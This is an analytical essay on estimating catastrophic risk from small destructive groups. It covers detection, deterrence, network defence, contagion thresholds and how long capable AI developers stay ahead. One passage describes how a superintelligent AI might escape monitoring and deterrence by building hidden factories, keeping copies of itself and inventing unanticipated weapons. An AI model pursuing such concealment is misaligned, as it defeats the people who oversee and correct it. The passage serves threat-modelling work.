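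yearly risk ≈ people with the means × chance that each tries in a year × chance that an attempt succeeds

If a million people have the means, one in a million of them tries each year, and 1% of attempts succeed, the risk is 1% a year, or about 63% over a century. The table shows what might happen if access spread to ten times as many people.

| Who gains access | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Nobody new | 1% |
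| Nine million people just like the first million | about 10% |
| Nine million people whose attempts succeed a tenth as often | 1.9% |
| Nine million people who succeed a tenth as often but try ten times as often | about 10% |

The effect of wider access therefore depends on how skilled the newcomers are. If they are clumsy, nine million of them add less risk than the first million experts did. However, a technology that widens access often also makes attempts more likely to succeed. If ten million people had the means and 10% of attempts succeeded, we would expect one success a year.

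Bostrom's figure of one in a million is the share of people who belong to the residual, not the share who attack in a given year. If a million people have the means, about one of them is a member at any time. If each member makes a single attempt in a working life of 50 years, there is one attempt every 50 years, and the yearly risk in the example falls from 1% to 0.02%. But the rate may rise, because Bostrom expects the idea to occur to more people after someone carries out the first attack.

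In this formula, halving the number of people who want to attack halves the risk. Bostrom estimates that for easily used weapons it would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%, because he is very unsure how many attackers it would take to cause devastation. Suppose there are 10,000 attackers, and devastation requires some number between one and 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. The chance of devastation would be 100% with all 10,000 attackers and still about 92% with 5,000. The formula fits a weapon that few people can use, where the number of attempts is small, while Bostrom's estimate fits one that almost anyone can use.

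### How long a civilisation might last

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses a similar model to estimate how long a civilisation can keep communicating with other stars. E is the number of people, groups or states able to end the civilisation, and P is the chance that each of them does so in a given year. The chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(Ey), so the median survival time is about 0.7 / (E × P) years.

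If 10,000 people have the means to cause ruin and each has a one in ten million chance of using them each year, the median time to ruin is about 700 years, and the chance of ruin within the first ten years is 1%. Sotos also imagines a future in which a million hospital employees routinely engineer viruses to treat cancer. To keep the ten-year risk at 1%, each employee's yearly chance of causing ruin would have to be below one in a billion, which he thinks human nature may not allow.

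To see how large E might become, Sotos searched PubMed, an index of medical research, for papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. The papers listed about 1.56 million different author names, roughly 180,000 of which appeared on five or more papers. He accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms. Nobody has shown that any of them could end a civilisation, so the count is best read as the number of people who might be able to use a dangerous method if someone found one.

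The model assumes that E and P stay constant, that people act independently, and that an attack always works. The last assumption has a large effect. With 180,000 people and a one in a million chance that each tries in a given year, the median is under four years. If only 1% of attempts succeed, it is about 385 years. Growth in access shortens the median. If E rises by 1% a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190.

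Sotos says his results are a best case for any given average P, because variation in P would only shorten survival. This is true of variation between people, but uncertainty about the level of P for everyone makes survival more likely. A civilisation with a yearly risk of exactly 1% has less than a 0.1% chance of lasting 700 years. If the risk is equally likely to be 2% or zero, the average is still 1%, but the chance of lasting 700 years is just over 50%.

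The same point weakens his explanation of why we see no other civilisations. He calculates that if a civilisation has a million capable individuals, each with a one-in-a-billion chance per year of ending it, only one civilisation in 10^24 would still be communicating after 56,000 years. That result requires nearly all civilisations to face about the same danger. If one in a million found a way to avoid it, far more would still be communicating.

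Sotos sets out to generalise a 2013 model by Joshua Cooper. Cooper assumed that each of ten billion people had a one in ten million chance per year of releasing a germ that kills about half of the population, and found that humanity would last 8,000 years on average before fewer than 4,000 people were left. If the attacks are independent, these numbers imply about 1,000 attacks in the first year. The population would collapse almost at once, and for most of the 8,000 years humanity would be a small remnant with few attackers. A long average time to extinction is therefore compatible with civilisation ending very soon.

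Sotos argues that E could stay above zero for a long time even if defences usually catch up, because one danger may follow another. If biology allowed a million different attacks and each took a year to counter, people would be exposed for a million years. He adds that a defence has to reach the whole population before an attack takes hold, which may mean making and distributing billions of doses. But he assumes that each defence works against only one attack. A defence that stopped a whole class of attacks would greatly shorten the period of danger.

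### Whether skill and destructive intent go together

The estimates so far assume that people with the means to cause destruction are as likely to want it as anyone else. The risk would be lower if skilled people were much less likely to want it, and people able to finish a demanding degree might seem to have too much to lose.

Gambetta and Hertog (2009), in *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?*, compiled a list of 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world and found information about the education of 284. Of these, 69% had at least begun higher education, compared with an enrolment rate of about 12% in the Arab world in the 1980s. Even if none of the other 120 had, the proportion would be 48.5%.

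Engineers made up 44% of those whose subject was known, although only 18% of male students in the countries concerned studied engineering. Gambetta and Hertog acknowledge that leaders and well-known attackers are more likely to appear in such a list, which may exaggerate the general level of education. But they see no reason why this should favour engineers over other graduates.

The pattern does not hold for every movement. Among 265 Islamist extremists in Western countries, the researchers could identify only 33 who had attended university, and conclude that most of the group had little education. Most right-wing extremists in Germany and Austria also had little education. Left-wing militants were often graduates, but according to Gambetta and Hertog's later book, *Engineers of jihad*, they had mostly studied the humanities and social sciences.

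None of this shows that groups recruit engineers for their technical ability. Gambetta and Hertog attribute the pattern to the frustrated ambitions of engineers in the Islamic world, combined with a certain mindset. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers reports that their research found no evidence that technical skills explain it. The groups had political and religious aims, so most of these people did not want to end civilisation. The studies do show that education does not always prevent violence.

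Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor who wanted to bring down industrial society, fits the definition of a destructive actor unusually well. He sent or planted bombs for 17 years but killed only three people.

Airline pilots offer a rough check on how often trusted people misuse the means they already have. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed his plane, killing all 150 people on board. If there are 300,000 airline pilots and one does this every ten years, the rate is about one in three million per pilot per year, among people whom airlines screen and colleagues observe. But a suicidal pilot may want nothing beyond the crash, so the rate for people who want to end civilisation is probably much lower.

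Groups with money have also failed to cause destruction on the scale they sought. Bostrom describes Aum Shinrikyo in 1995 and al-Qaeda in 2001 as well resourced. Both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them. Their record suggests that the risk stayed down because attempts were unlikely to succeed, not because too few people were willing to try. Better technology could therefore raise the risk without changing anyone's motives.

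Sceptics can reasonably doubt both the size of the residual and its competence. If only one person in a billion belonged to it and tried each year, the risk in the first example would be 0.001% a year, or 0.1% over a century instead of 63%. Researchers can't yet tell whether the proportion is closer to one in a million or one in a billion, because surveys and crime records are weak evidence of what people would do with a weapon that doesn't exist.

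The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply to Bostrom called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that the danger is rising. He has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more harm with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes or hacking. He also worries that reasoning from extreme and very unlikely scenarios leads to bad policy, much as extreme cases lead to bad law. The lack of data is a fair challenge to anyone who claims that the trend is already visible, but a weaker one to Bostrom's hypothesis, which concerns an invention that might arrive without any such trend.

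### The attacker's many steps

Even a capable and determined attacker has to prepare without anyone noticing. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, such as buying equipment, recruiting a helper and testing a device, and that each step has an independent 10% chance of exposing it. The chance that the attack stays hidden is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If the 1% success rate in the earlier example leaves out the chance of detection, including it would cut the yearly risk from 1% to about 0.12%.

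Defenders need to notice only one sign of an intrusion to start responding. An intruder who moves to more computers leaves more signs, so larger intrusions are more likely to be detected. Richard Bejtlich, a computer security specialist, called this the intruder's dilemma in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009). It is the counterpart of the defender's need to cover every point.

Detection depends on what defenders can observe. Bejtlich points out that a security team often doesn't own the computers it protects and can't decide what information they record. Outside computing, too, a chemical supplier may notice a strange order, but nobody sees what a person reads at home or builds in a garage, so some of the 20 steps may carry no risk of detection.

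In *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), Bejtlich argues that no intruder is too clever to detect, because intruders generally can't hide perfectly for ever. He accepts that short stays and small thefts are harder to spot. His argument therefore applies best to spies, who want to remain inside a system for years. A destructive group can leave, or stop hiding, as soon as it has done the damage.

Several other things could make the figure of 12% too low:

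- **Some attackers are more careful than others.** If half of them never expose themselves and the other half have a 20% chance of doing so at each step, the average at the first step is still 10%, but about 51% of attacks stay hidden.
- **A response takes time.** If the police need as long to act as the attacker needs for the last five steps, only the first 15 give useful warning, and the chance of getting through rises to 21%.
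- **Technology can remove steps.** A tool that reduces the attack from 20 steps to five raises the chance of staying hidden to 59%, even if the police are as good as before.

The number of attackers matters as well. If 20 groups each have an independent 12% chance of staying hidden, there is about a 92% chance that at least one of them does.

An unexpected clue can also lead to an attacker. Investigators failed to identify Kaczynski for 17 years, until newspapers published his manifesto and his brother recognised the writing. His wish to explain himself exposed him to a risk that someone who wanted only destruction might have avoided.

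### Penalties, and people who do not fear them

The risk of being caught may deter some attacks. Cryptographers made this idea precise for situations where several parties want to calculate something together without revealing their private information, as in an electronic auction. Older methods assumed either that everyone would follow the rules, which gives weak protection, or that some parties would do anything to cheat, which requires a great deal of computation to guard against.

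Aumann and Lindell (2007), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, proposed a middle case, the *covert adversary*, which is willing to cheat but does not want to be found out, like a company that would lose its reputation if caught. Their method guarantees that the honest parties detect any successful cheating with probability at least ε, called the deterrence factor.

In the basic design, one party prepares two scrambled copies of the program that will do the calculation. The other party picks one at random to be opened, checks it, and then uses the unopened copy. Someone who has tampered with one copy has a 50% chance of being caught. With ten copies, nine of them opened, the chance is 90%. Cheating can still succeed, but anyone who cares enough about being caught has good reason not to try it.

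The penalty needed to deter cheating depends on whether a cheat who is caught keeps the gain. Let G be the gain, L the penalty and ε the probability of detection. Cheating is worthwhile when (1 − ε)G > εL if detection cancels the gain, and when G > εL if it doesn't. Aumann and Lindell define security for both cases.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if detection cancels the gain | Penalty needed if the cheat keeps the gain |
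|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 times the gain | 10 times the gain |
| 50% | equal to the gain | 2 times the gain |
| 90% | about 0.1 times the gain | about 1.1 times the gain |

Better detection therefore helps much more when it comes early enough to stop the attack. If investigators can only identify attackers afterwards, the penalty has to outweigh what the attackers gain, however good the investigators are. Investigators may also need proof. *Calling out cheaters* points out that the honest parties in the basic model can't convince a judge that someone cheated, and proposes a version in which detection also produces a certificate that they can publish.

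Members of Bostrom's residual may not fear any available penalty. He concludes that deterrence is inadequate against sufficiently destructive technologies even if the authorities are certain to catch every attacker. This is right where one undeterred person is enough to cause a catastrophe. But most would-be attackers may be less committed. If fear of prison would stop 95 out of 100 of them, deterrence cuts the number of attempts by 95%, and where attempts are rare it cuts the risk by the same proportion. An undeterrable leader may also depend on suppliers and helpers who do fear prison.

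If society could not survive an attack, nobody would be left to punish the attacker, so even a 100% chance of exposure afterwards would be irrelevant. Exposure beforehand still matters, because the police can arrest someone who doesn't fear them. Against the most dangerous attackers and the most destructive weapons, the threat of punishment adds little, so detection has to come early enough to stop the attack.

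### Attackers that could act out of sight

Some people who worry about superintelligent AI think such a system would escape detection and deterrence. It could build factories underground or in space, where its rivals could not monitor them. It would not need human accomplices who might talk, and it could invent weapons that nobody knew to look for. If it kept copies of itself elsewhere, the threat of retaliation against any one copy would hardly deter it.

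In the 20-step example, a system that cut the chance of exposure at each step from 10% to 0.1% would stay hidden 98% of the time. Bejtlich's rule about large intrusions would give little reassurance, because it depends on the activity happening where someone can observe it.

The objection is much stronger for a system that has already established itself beyond observation than for one that is still trying to. A system that is still trying would need computers, electricity, materials and transport, most of which belong to other people at first. Its early steps to get them could expose it, especially if the owners had comparable AI systems looking for signs of such a build-up. The number of steps it would have to take in view of others is unknown, and the estimate depends heavily on that number. If each visible step carried a 10% chance of exposure, the system would stay hidden 12% of the time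 with 20 steps, but 81% of the time with two.

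## Whether connections help capable actors more than destructive ones

The owners of computers, power lines and factories are more likely to notice a hidden attacker if they tell one another what they see. This is a *network effect*, in which something becomes more useful to each member as more people join. A telephone, for example, is useless to someone who has nobody to call.

Connections can help protectors. A software repair or a vaccine design takes the same work whether it serves ten people or ten million. Specialists can each do the part of a job that they do best. Warnings can also spread. Suppose an attacker tries the same trick on 100 organisations in turn, and each has a 10% chance of noticing it in time. If they don't share warnings, the trick will work on about 90 of them. If the first one to notice the trick immediately warns the rest, it will work on only about nine.

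### Counting connections

Bob Metcalfe, who co-invented the Ethernet system for linking computers, argued that the value of a network grows as the square of the number of its users, because n members can form n(n − 1)/2 different pairs. *A refutation of Metcalfe's Law* (Odlyzko and Tilly, 2005) argues that this is a significant overestimate because it treats every connection as equally valuable, and proposes that value grows like n log n. This follows if each member's second most useful contact is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, since the total value of a member's contacts then grows roughly with the logarithm of n.

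The table compares 1,000 protectors with ten attackers.

| Measure | 1,000 protectors | 10 attackers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| n log n (logarithm to base 10) | 3,000 | 10 | 300 |
| Number of pairs | 499,500 | 45 | 11,100 |

The choice of rule also affects how much two groups gain by merging. If two groups of 1,000 protectors merge, the number of pairs roughly doubles, from 999,000 to 1,999,000. Under the n log n rule, the total value rises by only 10%. Odlyzko and Tilly thought this slower growth helped explain why the owners of networks still argued about whether to link them.

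In *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networks*, a reply to his critics, Metcalfe (2006) admitted that nobody had tested his law against real networks, and that "connected" and "value" are hard to quantify. He thought the law applied mostly to small networks approaching the size at which their benefits exceed their costs. He also suggested that value might fall beyond some size, since people already received far too much email. Defenders have a similar problem when they must find a real warning among thousands of false ones.

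The three ratios count people or possible conversations. They don't measure protective force, which also depends on whether anyone has something useful to say, how many targets need protection, and how hard the attack is to stop. In Anderson's example of the million bugs, a defender with 10,000 times the attacker's effort still nearly always missed the attacker's bug, so a ratio of 11,100 would not be reassuring by itself.

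### Three ways to combine effort

It is more useful to ask how the members' efforts combine. Public goods benefit everyone in a group, whether or not they helped to provide them. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) distinguished between goods whose supply depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, on the smallest effort or on the largest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates these cases with a city's defences. The strength of a wall may depend on the builders' combined work. If its height varies, the lowest point matters most, and if there are several walls, only the highest matters.

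Extra members affect the three cases very differently. Suppose each member can do one hour of work, has a 0.2% chance of discovering a vaccine, and has a 99.9% chance of keeping a shared password safe.

| What counts | 10 members | 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts: hours of work | 10 | 1,000 |
| Best effort: chance that someone discovers the vaccine | 2% | 86% |
| Weakest effort: chance that everyone keeps the password safe | 99% | 37% |

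Larger numbers therefore help a great deal with research and with any labour that people can pool, but they do harm where any one member can let an attacker in. Most real defences combine these cases. For example, one laboratory may design a vaccine, thousands of workers may make and deliver it, and a single careless supplier may spoil a batch.

### Leaving the work to others

The table assumes that every member makes an effort, but each would rather leave the work to others, as in the hunt for a destructive group. Varian shows that when the result depends on total effort, the member with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work.

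Suppose two companies use the same program, and its chance of failing is e^(−x) if they spend x million dollars on it in total. A company that would lose v million dollars from a failure keeps spending until another dollar would save it less than a dollar, which happens when the chance of failure reaches 1/v. The first company would lose $10 million, so it stops at 10%. The second would lose $5 million and would have stopped at 20%, so it spends nothing. Together they would lose $15 million, so they would do best jointly by reducing the chance of failure to about 6.7%.

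The waste grows with the size of the group. If 1,000 companies would each lose $10 million, they still stop at a 10% chance of failure, as a single company would, because each considers only its own loss. The group as a whole would do best to reduce that chance to 0.01%. This would cost about $9,200 per company and cut each company's expected loss from $1 million to $1,000.

The member who pays to prevent a failure may also not be the one who could do so most cheaply. A hospital that badly needs a program to work may pay to repair it, although the developer could have done so for less. Varian proposes that the member who can prevent failure most cheaply should pay a fine equal to what a failure costs everyone else. If the first of the two companies had to pay for the second's losses too, it would choose the 6.7% that is best for both.

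When a group is only as safe as its least careful member, nobody can leave the work to others, but the others have no reason to do more than that member does. In the same example, a newcomer who would lose only $2 million stops adding effort once the chance of failure is down to 50%, and then everyone else does too. Varian finds that groups become less reliable as they grow if their members differ, since a larger group is more likely to include someone with less at stake or higher costs. Size makes no difference if all the members are identical.

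Hirshleifer concluded that people fall short of the best effort by less when the weakest effort counts than when efforts add up, and by more when only the best effort counts. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with volunteers who made their contributions in turn, and the results strongly supported it. This is awkward for capable actors. Discovery is one of the tasks at which large numbers could help them most, and also the one that people are most tempted to leave to somebody else. (Hirshleifer thought the weakest-link case might explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when the survival of a community may depend on each person doing their duty.)

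### When other people's carelessness makes care pointless

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie. The bag containing it had started its journey in Malta, on another airline, and nobody inspected it when it changed planes at Frankfurt and London. Pan Am could have searched every bag its own passengers checked in without finding the bomb.

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models this problem with two airlines that each decide whether to pay 95 for a system that screens their own passengers' bags. An explosion would cost an airline 1,000, and damage can happen only once. Without screening, an airline has a 10% chance of an explosion from one of its own bags and a 20% chance of passing a bomb to the other airline.

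If the other airline screens its bags, screening costs 95 and removes an expected loss of 100, so it is worthwhile. If the other airline does not, screening is worth only 80, because in 20% of cases the other airline's bomb would have destroyed the plane anyway. So either both airlines screen or neither does, and both outcomes are stable. Each airline pays 95 when both screen and has an expected loss of 280 when neither does. Both would much prefer that both screen, but neither can bring that about alone.

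With ten identical airlines, the model has a tipping point. Screening is worth 95.6 to an airline if two of the other nine do not screen, and 93.5 if three do not. So once seven of the ten have installed screening, the other three will want it too. A government might need to compel or subsidise only those seven. Brookings' *Interdependent security implications for homeland security policy and other areas* notes that a single company in a strategic position may sometimes be enough to get the rest to follow. Heal and Kunreuther work out when this happens among companies that are not identical.

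Connections can reduce the value of protecting yourself much more in computer networks than among airlines, because a virus can copy itself to every machine it reaches. Screening is still worth about 82 to one of ten airlines when the other nine don't screen. But if there are ten computers and each of the other nine has an independent 20% chance of infecting yours, protecting your own is worth only about 13. Kunreuther and Heal show that this value approaches zero as the number of unprotected machines grows.

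*Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) describes the opposite situation, in which people have less reason to protect themselves as more of the others do so. Vaccination is the familiar example, since someone surrounded by vaccinated people is unlikely to catch the disease. Both patterns lead to too little protection, but they need different remedies. The airlines need one push past the tipping point, after which each has its own reason to continue, while a vaccination programme needs steady support because its success weakens people's reasons to take part.

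### How much protection stops contagion

The connections that carry warnings and repairs can also carry infections, stolen passwords and harmful programs. A published attack method is available to every attacker, just as a published repair is available to every defender. The benefit attackers get from a contagious weapon depends on how many people are vulnerable to it.

Suppose each case of an infection causes R new cases when nobody is protected. If a fraction p of the population is fully protected, and people meet at random, each case causes only R(1 − p) new ones. The outbreak shrinks when this number is below 1, which happens when p is greater than 1 − 1/R. If R is 3, protecting two thirds of the population stops the outbreak from growing.

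| Share protected (R = 3) | New cases per case | Size of the tenth generation after one case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 59,049 |
| Half | 1.5 | about 58 |
| Two thirds | 1 | 1 |
| Four fifths | 0.6 | fewer than 0.01 |

The remaining third is safe from a large outbreak without doing anything, which is one of the best reasons to think that active people can protect passive ones. But the required share rises with R, to 83% if each case causes six more and 95% if each causes 20. It also rises if protection is imperfect. With R = 3 and a vaccine that works in 80% of people, 83% of the population would need to be vaccinated.

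Some places can remain dangerously exposed even when average protection is high. Suppose half of all towns protect everyone and the other half protect only a third of their people. Two thirds of the population is then protected, but if people mostly meet others from their own town, each case in the second group of towns still causes two more. The differences are even greater among computers, because a few connect to thousands of others. Protecting those few can do more good than protecting many ordinary machines, and their connections also give attackers a reason to target them first.

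The threshold also applies only to spread. If four fifths of the population has protection, each initial case leads to about 2.5 cases in total, counting itself. An attacker who starts one infection achieves little, but one who starts 100,000 in different places causes about 250,000 cases. Stopping contagion makes the harm roughly proportional to the attacker's own effort, so superior resources help again.

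### The same system everywhere

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update to a product that protects computers from attack. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and broadcasters around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand, which took days.

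The outage was accidental, and fewer than 1% of Windows computers crashed. The damage was widespread because many important organisations had bought the same protection and received the same update at almost the same time. The same arrangement allows one company's specialists to protect thousands of organisations within minutes. The outage shows how quickly a fault can spread through such a channel. It is weaker evidence of what a small group could do, because an attacker would first have to take over the channel, which the company has strong reasons to guard. But an attacker who succeeded could send something more harmful than a faulty update.

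Using several different systems reduces this danger but makes smaller failures more frequent. Suppose that 1,000 organisations all use one system, and that attackers have a 10% chance each year of finding a flaw that brings it down. In most years nothing happens, but once a decade on average all 1,000 fail together. If the organisations divide equally among ten systems with the same independent risk, an average of 100 organisations still fail each year. The chance that at least one system fails in a given year rises to 65%, but the chance that all ten fail is only 1 in 10 billion. A society worried about ruin should prefer ten systems, but individual companies may prefer the common one, because it is often cheaper and their own risk is the same either way.

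Variety also means that defenders have to find and repair flaws in ten systems rather than one, so with the same total resources, each system may be less secure than a single shared one would have been. Releasing updates in stages is an easier precaution. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1% of its customers' machines first and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million. But urgent repairs would also take longer to reach everyone, giving attackers more time to use the flaw.

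### What secrecy costs a destructive group

Connections are dangerous for people who have to hide. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, point out that terrorists and intelligence agencies switch between attacker and defender depending on who is looking for whom. Terrorists who attack a country need only one success, but when the agencies hunt them, a single discovery by any agency may expose the whole group, so every member has to stay hidden.

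In their model, each side's chance of winning is its effort divided by the combined effort of both sides. A side's effort is that of its best member if it needs only one success, and that of its weakest member if a single failure defeats it. Suppose each person on both sides values victory at 100 units of effort, and each side gets the best result its members can agree on. One member of the first side then puts in 25 units and the rest put in none, while every member of the second side has to put in 25. Each side has a 50% chance of winning, whatever the sizes of the groups. Ten conspirators would therefore put 250 units into hiding to match the 25 that one agency puts into looking for them. The model also implies that the agencies with the most at stake may leave the search to one with less at stake, which will try less hard.

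The need for secrecy limits how large a destructive group can usefully become, a limit that protectors who work openly do not face. If each member has an independent 2% chance per year of exposing the plot, perhaps through a careless remark, an arrest or a change of heart, a group of ten has an 82% chance of staying hidden for a year, a group of 100 has a 13% chance, and a group of 1,000 has almost none. If the work a group can do is proportional to its size, but an exposed group achieves nothing, the best size is about 50 when each member's risk is 2% and about 20 when it is 5%.

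Secrecy also makes the members of a group less useful to one another. Ten conspirators who all know each other have 45 connections, but police who arrest one of them can trace the other nine. If they instead form a chain in which each knows only the person on either side, an arrest exposes at most two others. But a message may then have to pass through nine links, and two members with related skills may never meet.

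The network analyst Valdis Krebs found something close to this second arrangement when he used news reports to map the relations among the 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001. They were on average 4.75 steps apart, which is far for such a small group. A few meetings temporarily created shortcuts that reduced the average to 2.79. A map drawn from news reports after the event probably misses some connections, so the true distances may have been shorter. The attacks needed only those 19 people and a small number of helpers, so limiting a network's size does not necessarily limit the harm it can do.

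A group can partly escape the limit by hiding only its plans. Aum Shinrikyo recruited thousands of followers openly as a religious organisation, and most of them knew nothing about its weapons. Recruiting openly gave it money, buildings and a supply of graduates. It probably would have gathered less if everyone had known its plans.

### Finding helpers, or doing without them

In his reply to critics, Metcalfe argued that a social network forms around a shared interest only when enough people have that interest to make the connections worth their cost. If C is the cost of connecting each member and A is the value of each connection, the smallest viable size is C/A. As the internet reduces C, rarer interests can support a group, which is more worrying here than Metcalfe's law.

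Very few people want to destroy civilisation. At Bostrom's figure of one in a million, a city of a million people would contain one such person, who would meet nobody there with the same aim. Online, that person could in principle find thousands of others. Easy communication therefore helps people with rare aims more than it helps the majority, who could always find one another.

Trust is harder to establish online, because someone looking for accomplices there can't easily tell them from police officers or informers. If half of those who offer to help are informers, the chance of recruiting three genuine helpers in a row is one in eight. But people who only read instructions or copy a published method don't have to trust anyone, so online communities may help lone attackers more than they help organised groups.

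AI assistants might replace missing members without adding to the risk of betrayal. In the earlier example, a lone attacker whose tools did the work of ten people would have a 98% chance of staying hidden for a year, compared with 82% for the group of ten. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude system to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, and that the AI did much of the technical work. This is some evidence that one person can now run an operation that used to need a team. However, the attacker wanted money rather than destruction, and the account comes from the company that sells the tool.

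It also matters that the company noticed, because an assistant that runs on its maker's computers leaves records that the maker can inspect. An attacker who uses one therefore risks exposure, much as they would with an accomplice who might talk to the police. A system that runs on the attacker's own computer doesn't carry that risk. Neither kind can yet replace every accomplice, because some attacks need people to buy materials, carry equipment or open a door.

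### Protecting people who do nothing

A capable minority can protect a passive majority most easily when the minority's work is easy to copy and reaches people without their having to act. Suppose each case of a computer infection causes three more, and a patch makes a machine immune. If users have to install the patch themselves and only half do, each case still causes 1.5 others and the infection grows. If the developer can install it automatically on 90% of machines, each case causes 0.3 others and the infection dies out.

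Somebody also needs a strong enough reason to pay for protection. In the model of shared software, the member with the most to lose does the work for everyone. If one company among the 1,000 would lose $1 billion from a failure, it would spend about $6.9 million and reduce the chance of failure to 0.1%, even if the others contributed nothing. Protection is therefore more secure when some capable actors have very large stakes. Where everyone's stake is small, protection depends on taxes, fines or an enforceable agreement.

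Weakest-link cases are the hardest for a minority, since its own care can't make up for other people's carelessness. It needs either the power to set a minimum standard for everyone or a way to stop depending on others. Kunreuther and Heal mention that the Israeli airline El Al was the only airline that inspected bags transferred to it from other airlines. This let El Al protect its passengers without persuading anyone else to change, but it had to do work the other airlines had left undone, and the inspections did nothing for those airlines' passengers.

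## Whether capable actors have a head start, and what they can do with it

A minority can prepare protection for everyone else only if it learns of a danger before somebody exploits it. The *head start* is the time between capable actors gaining a technology and destructive actors gaining it. Most of the recent attempts to measure it concern AI.

### Why the largest developers usually get there first

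Training an AI system takes a great deal of computation, and the cost keeps falling. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because chips had become cheaper and better algorithms needed less computation (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*).

"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" models a system's performance as a function of the money its developer spends on computation. Each year, a given budget buys better performance, which the paper calls the *performance effect*. A given level of performance also costs less each year, so more people can reach it, which the paper calls the *access effect*. Small groups can therefore reach last year's best performance while the largest developers move on to something better. New abilities,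 including dangerous ones, tend to appear first among the developers with the most money.

Suppose three developers have fixed budgets of $100 million, $1 million and $10,000, and the largest budget is just enough to produce a dangerous ability. Pilz and colleagues report that the performance per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years, and that the computation needed for image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these rates would cut the cost of the ability by a factor of about 3.6 each year.

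| Budget | Years until it buys the ability | Growth by then in what $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0 | none |
| $1 million | 3.6 | 100 times as much effective computation |
| $10,000 | 7.2 | 10,000 times as much |

If costs fell tenfold each year instead, the second developer would take two years to reach the first's present capability, and the first would still have 100 times as much computation. Faster progress therefore leaves the gap in resources unchanged but gives people less time to prepare.

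Large developers have also raised their spending. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. At the rates in the example, a developer that spends ten times as much as before extends its lead over everyone else by 1.8 years.

### When being ahead doesn't help

The largest developers lose their lead if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so extra money now buys almost no improvement, and smaller developers can catch up. Pilz and colleagues point out that a rich developer could still run more copies of its system, or run them faster, which would help with tasks such as searching software for flaws.

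A better system may also be of little use where attack is much easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein predictor that can't easily find a cure for a toxic agent somebody developed with a weaker one. In such a field, a head start lets capable actors learn of a threat early, but they may still have no defence against it.

Some dangerous abilities do not require a large budget. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computation as training GPT-3. A small laboratory might therefore be the first to build a dangerous biological tool. A large developer may also fail to notice what its system can do until after the public has it.

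In the simplest version of the model, people can use only the systems they train themselves. In reality, some developers publish a system's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone can then download, run and modify it. A thief might also steal the weights. A destructive group then has to pay only to run the system, so its own training budget hardly matters compared with how soon somebody with a large budget releases a system that has the relevant ability.

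### How long the head start is

The delay between the best closed systems and the best open-weight ones roughly measures this head start. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its other estimates, including one for hacking.

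The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also measures hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind.

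| Source | Ability | Period | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | up to June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The two organisations use different tests, so the last two rows don't show that the delay has grown again. When progress is fast, even a short delay can mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

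These figures compare release dates, and may understate the head start because developers can use a system before they release it. Other evidence suggests the head start is shorter than the figures imply. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes how the security company AISLE tested eight other models on flaws that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found. When given the relevant pieces of code, all eight recognised one of the flaws, including a small open model that costs very little to run. Results on a harder flaw were mixed. AISLE had also already chosen which code to show the models, whereas an attacker would have to search the whole program.

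Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer, where no developer can monitor their use, match the best systems within a year.

### Whether a few months are enough

The head start is useful only if protection reaches people before it ends. Suppose defenders repair a flaw on the first day, and every two months half of the organisations still exposed install the repair, or every 12 months for equipment that is hard to update. The table shows how many remain exposed when attackers catch up.

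| Head start | Still exposed if half update every 2 months | Still exposed if half update every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 25% | 79% |
| 7 months | 9% | 67% |
| 12 months | 1.6% | 50% |

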